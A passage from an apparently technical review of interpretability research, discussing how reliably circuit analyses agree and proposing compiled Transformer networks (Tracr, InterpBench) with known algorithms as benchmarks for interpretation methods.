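Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Two analyses chosen at random disagreed about the layers in 57% of cases overall, but in 27% when the circuits were equally large, compared with 38% for random circuits of equal size. The method therefore finds something real, but not reliably enough for two careful analysts to expect the same result. Mahale also found almost no correlation in what the different circuits did, which counts against the defence that they perform the same computation.

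Mahale studied only one model and one task, and more than half of the circuits came from a single measure of success. The result is still a reason to repeat the anchor analyses with different settings, because Zhang and colleagues mostly examined a few networks with one method each, and nobody knows how much their conclusions depend on those choices.

### Networks with a known algorithm

In an anchor experiment, researchers know the rule behind the data but not the algorithm the network has learned. If an interpretability method suggests that the network uses composition, they can't check that result against a known algorithm, as they could with a network built to contain one.

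Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built such networks with *Tracr*, software that translates a short program into the weights of a Transformer without any training. Their examples include programs that sort a sequence, count how often each token occurs and check whether brackets match. Researchers can apply an interpretation method to the network and compare the result with the program. Wang and colleagues' hand-built network for seven-step chains could serve the same purpose.

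Such networks also give the findings of Méloux and colleagues a practical use. Many explanations of a compiled network may also pass the usual tests, but researchers know which one is right. They could count how many wrong explanations pass a test and then look for a stricter one.

But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr keeps each piece of information in its own part of a row, whereas trained networks tend to mix many pieces together, so a method that works on a compiled network may fail on a trained one. To narrow this gap, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* on ordinary examples, but also swapped internal information between inputs during training and required each part to behave like the corresponding step of a chosen program. The resulting weights look more like those of a normally trained network, and the algorithm is still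 known.

Neither kind of network shows what ordinary training produces. Anchor functions are meant to test that, so the two approaches would work well together. For example, one could compile two networks without an attention mask for the identity task. One would carry the anchor forward and the other would bring the key item back, like the complete and stripped-down networks. If an interpretation method can't distinguish them, there is little reason to trust it on a trained anchor network.
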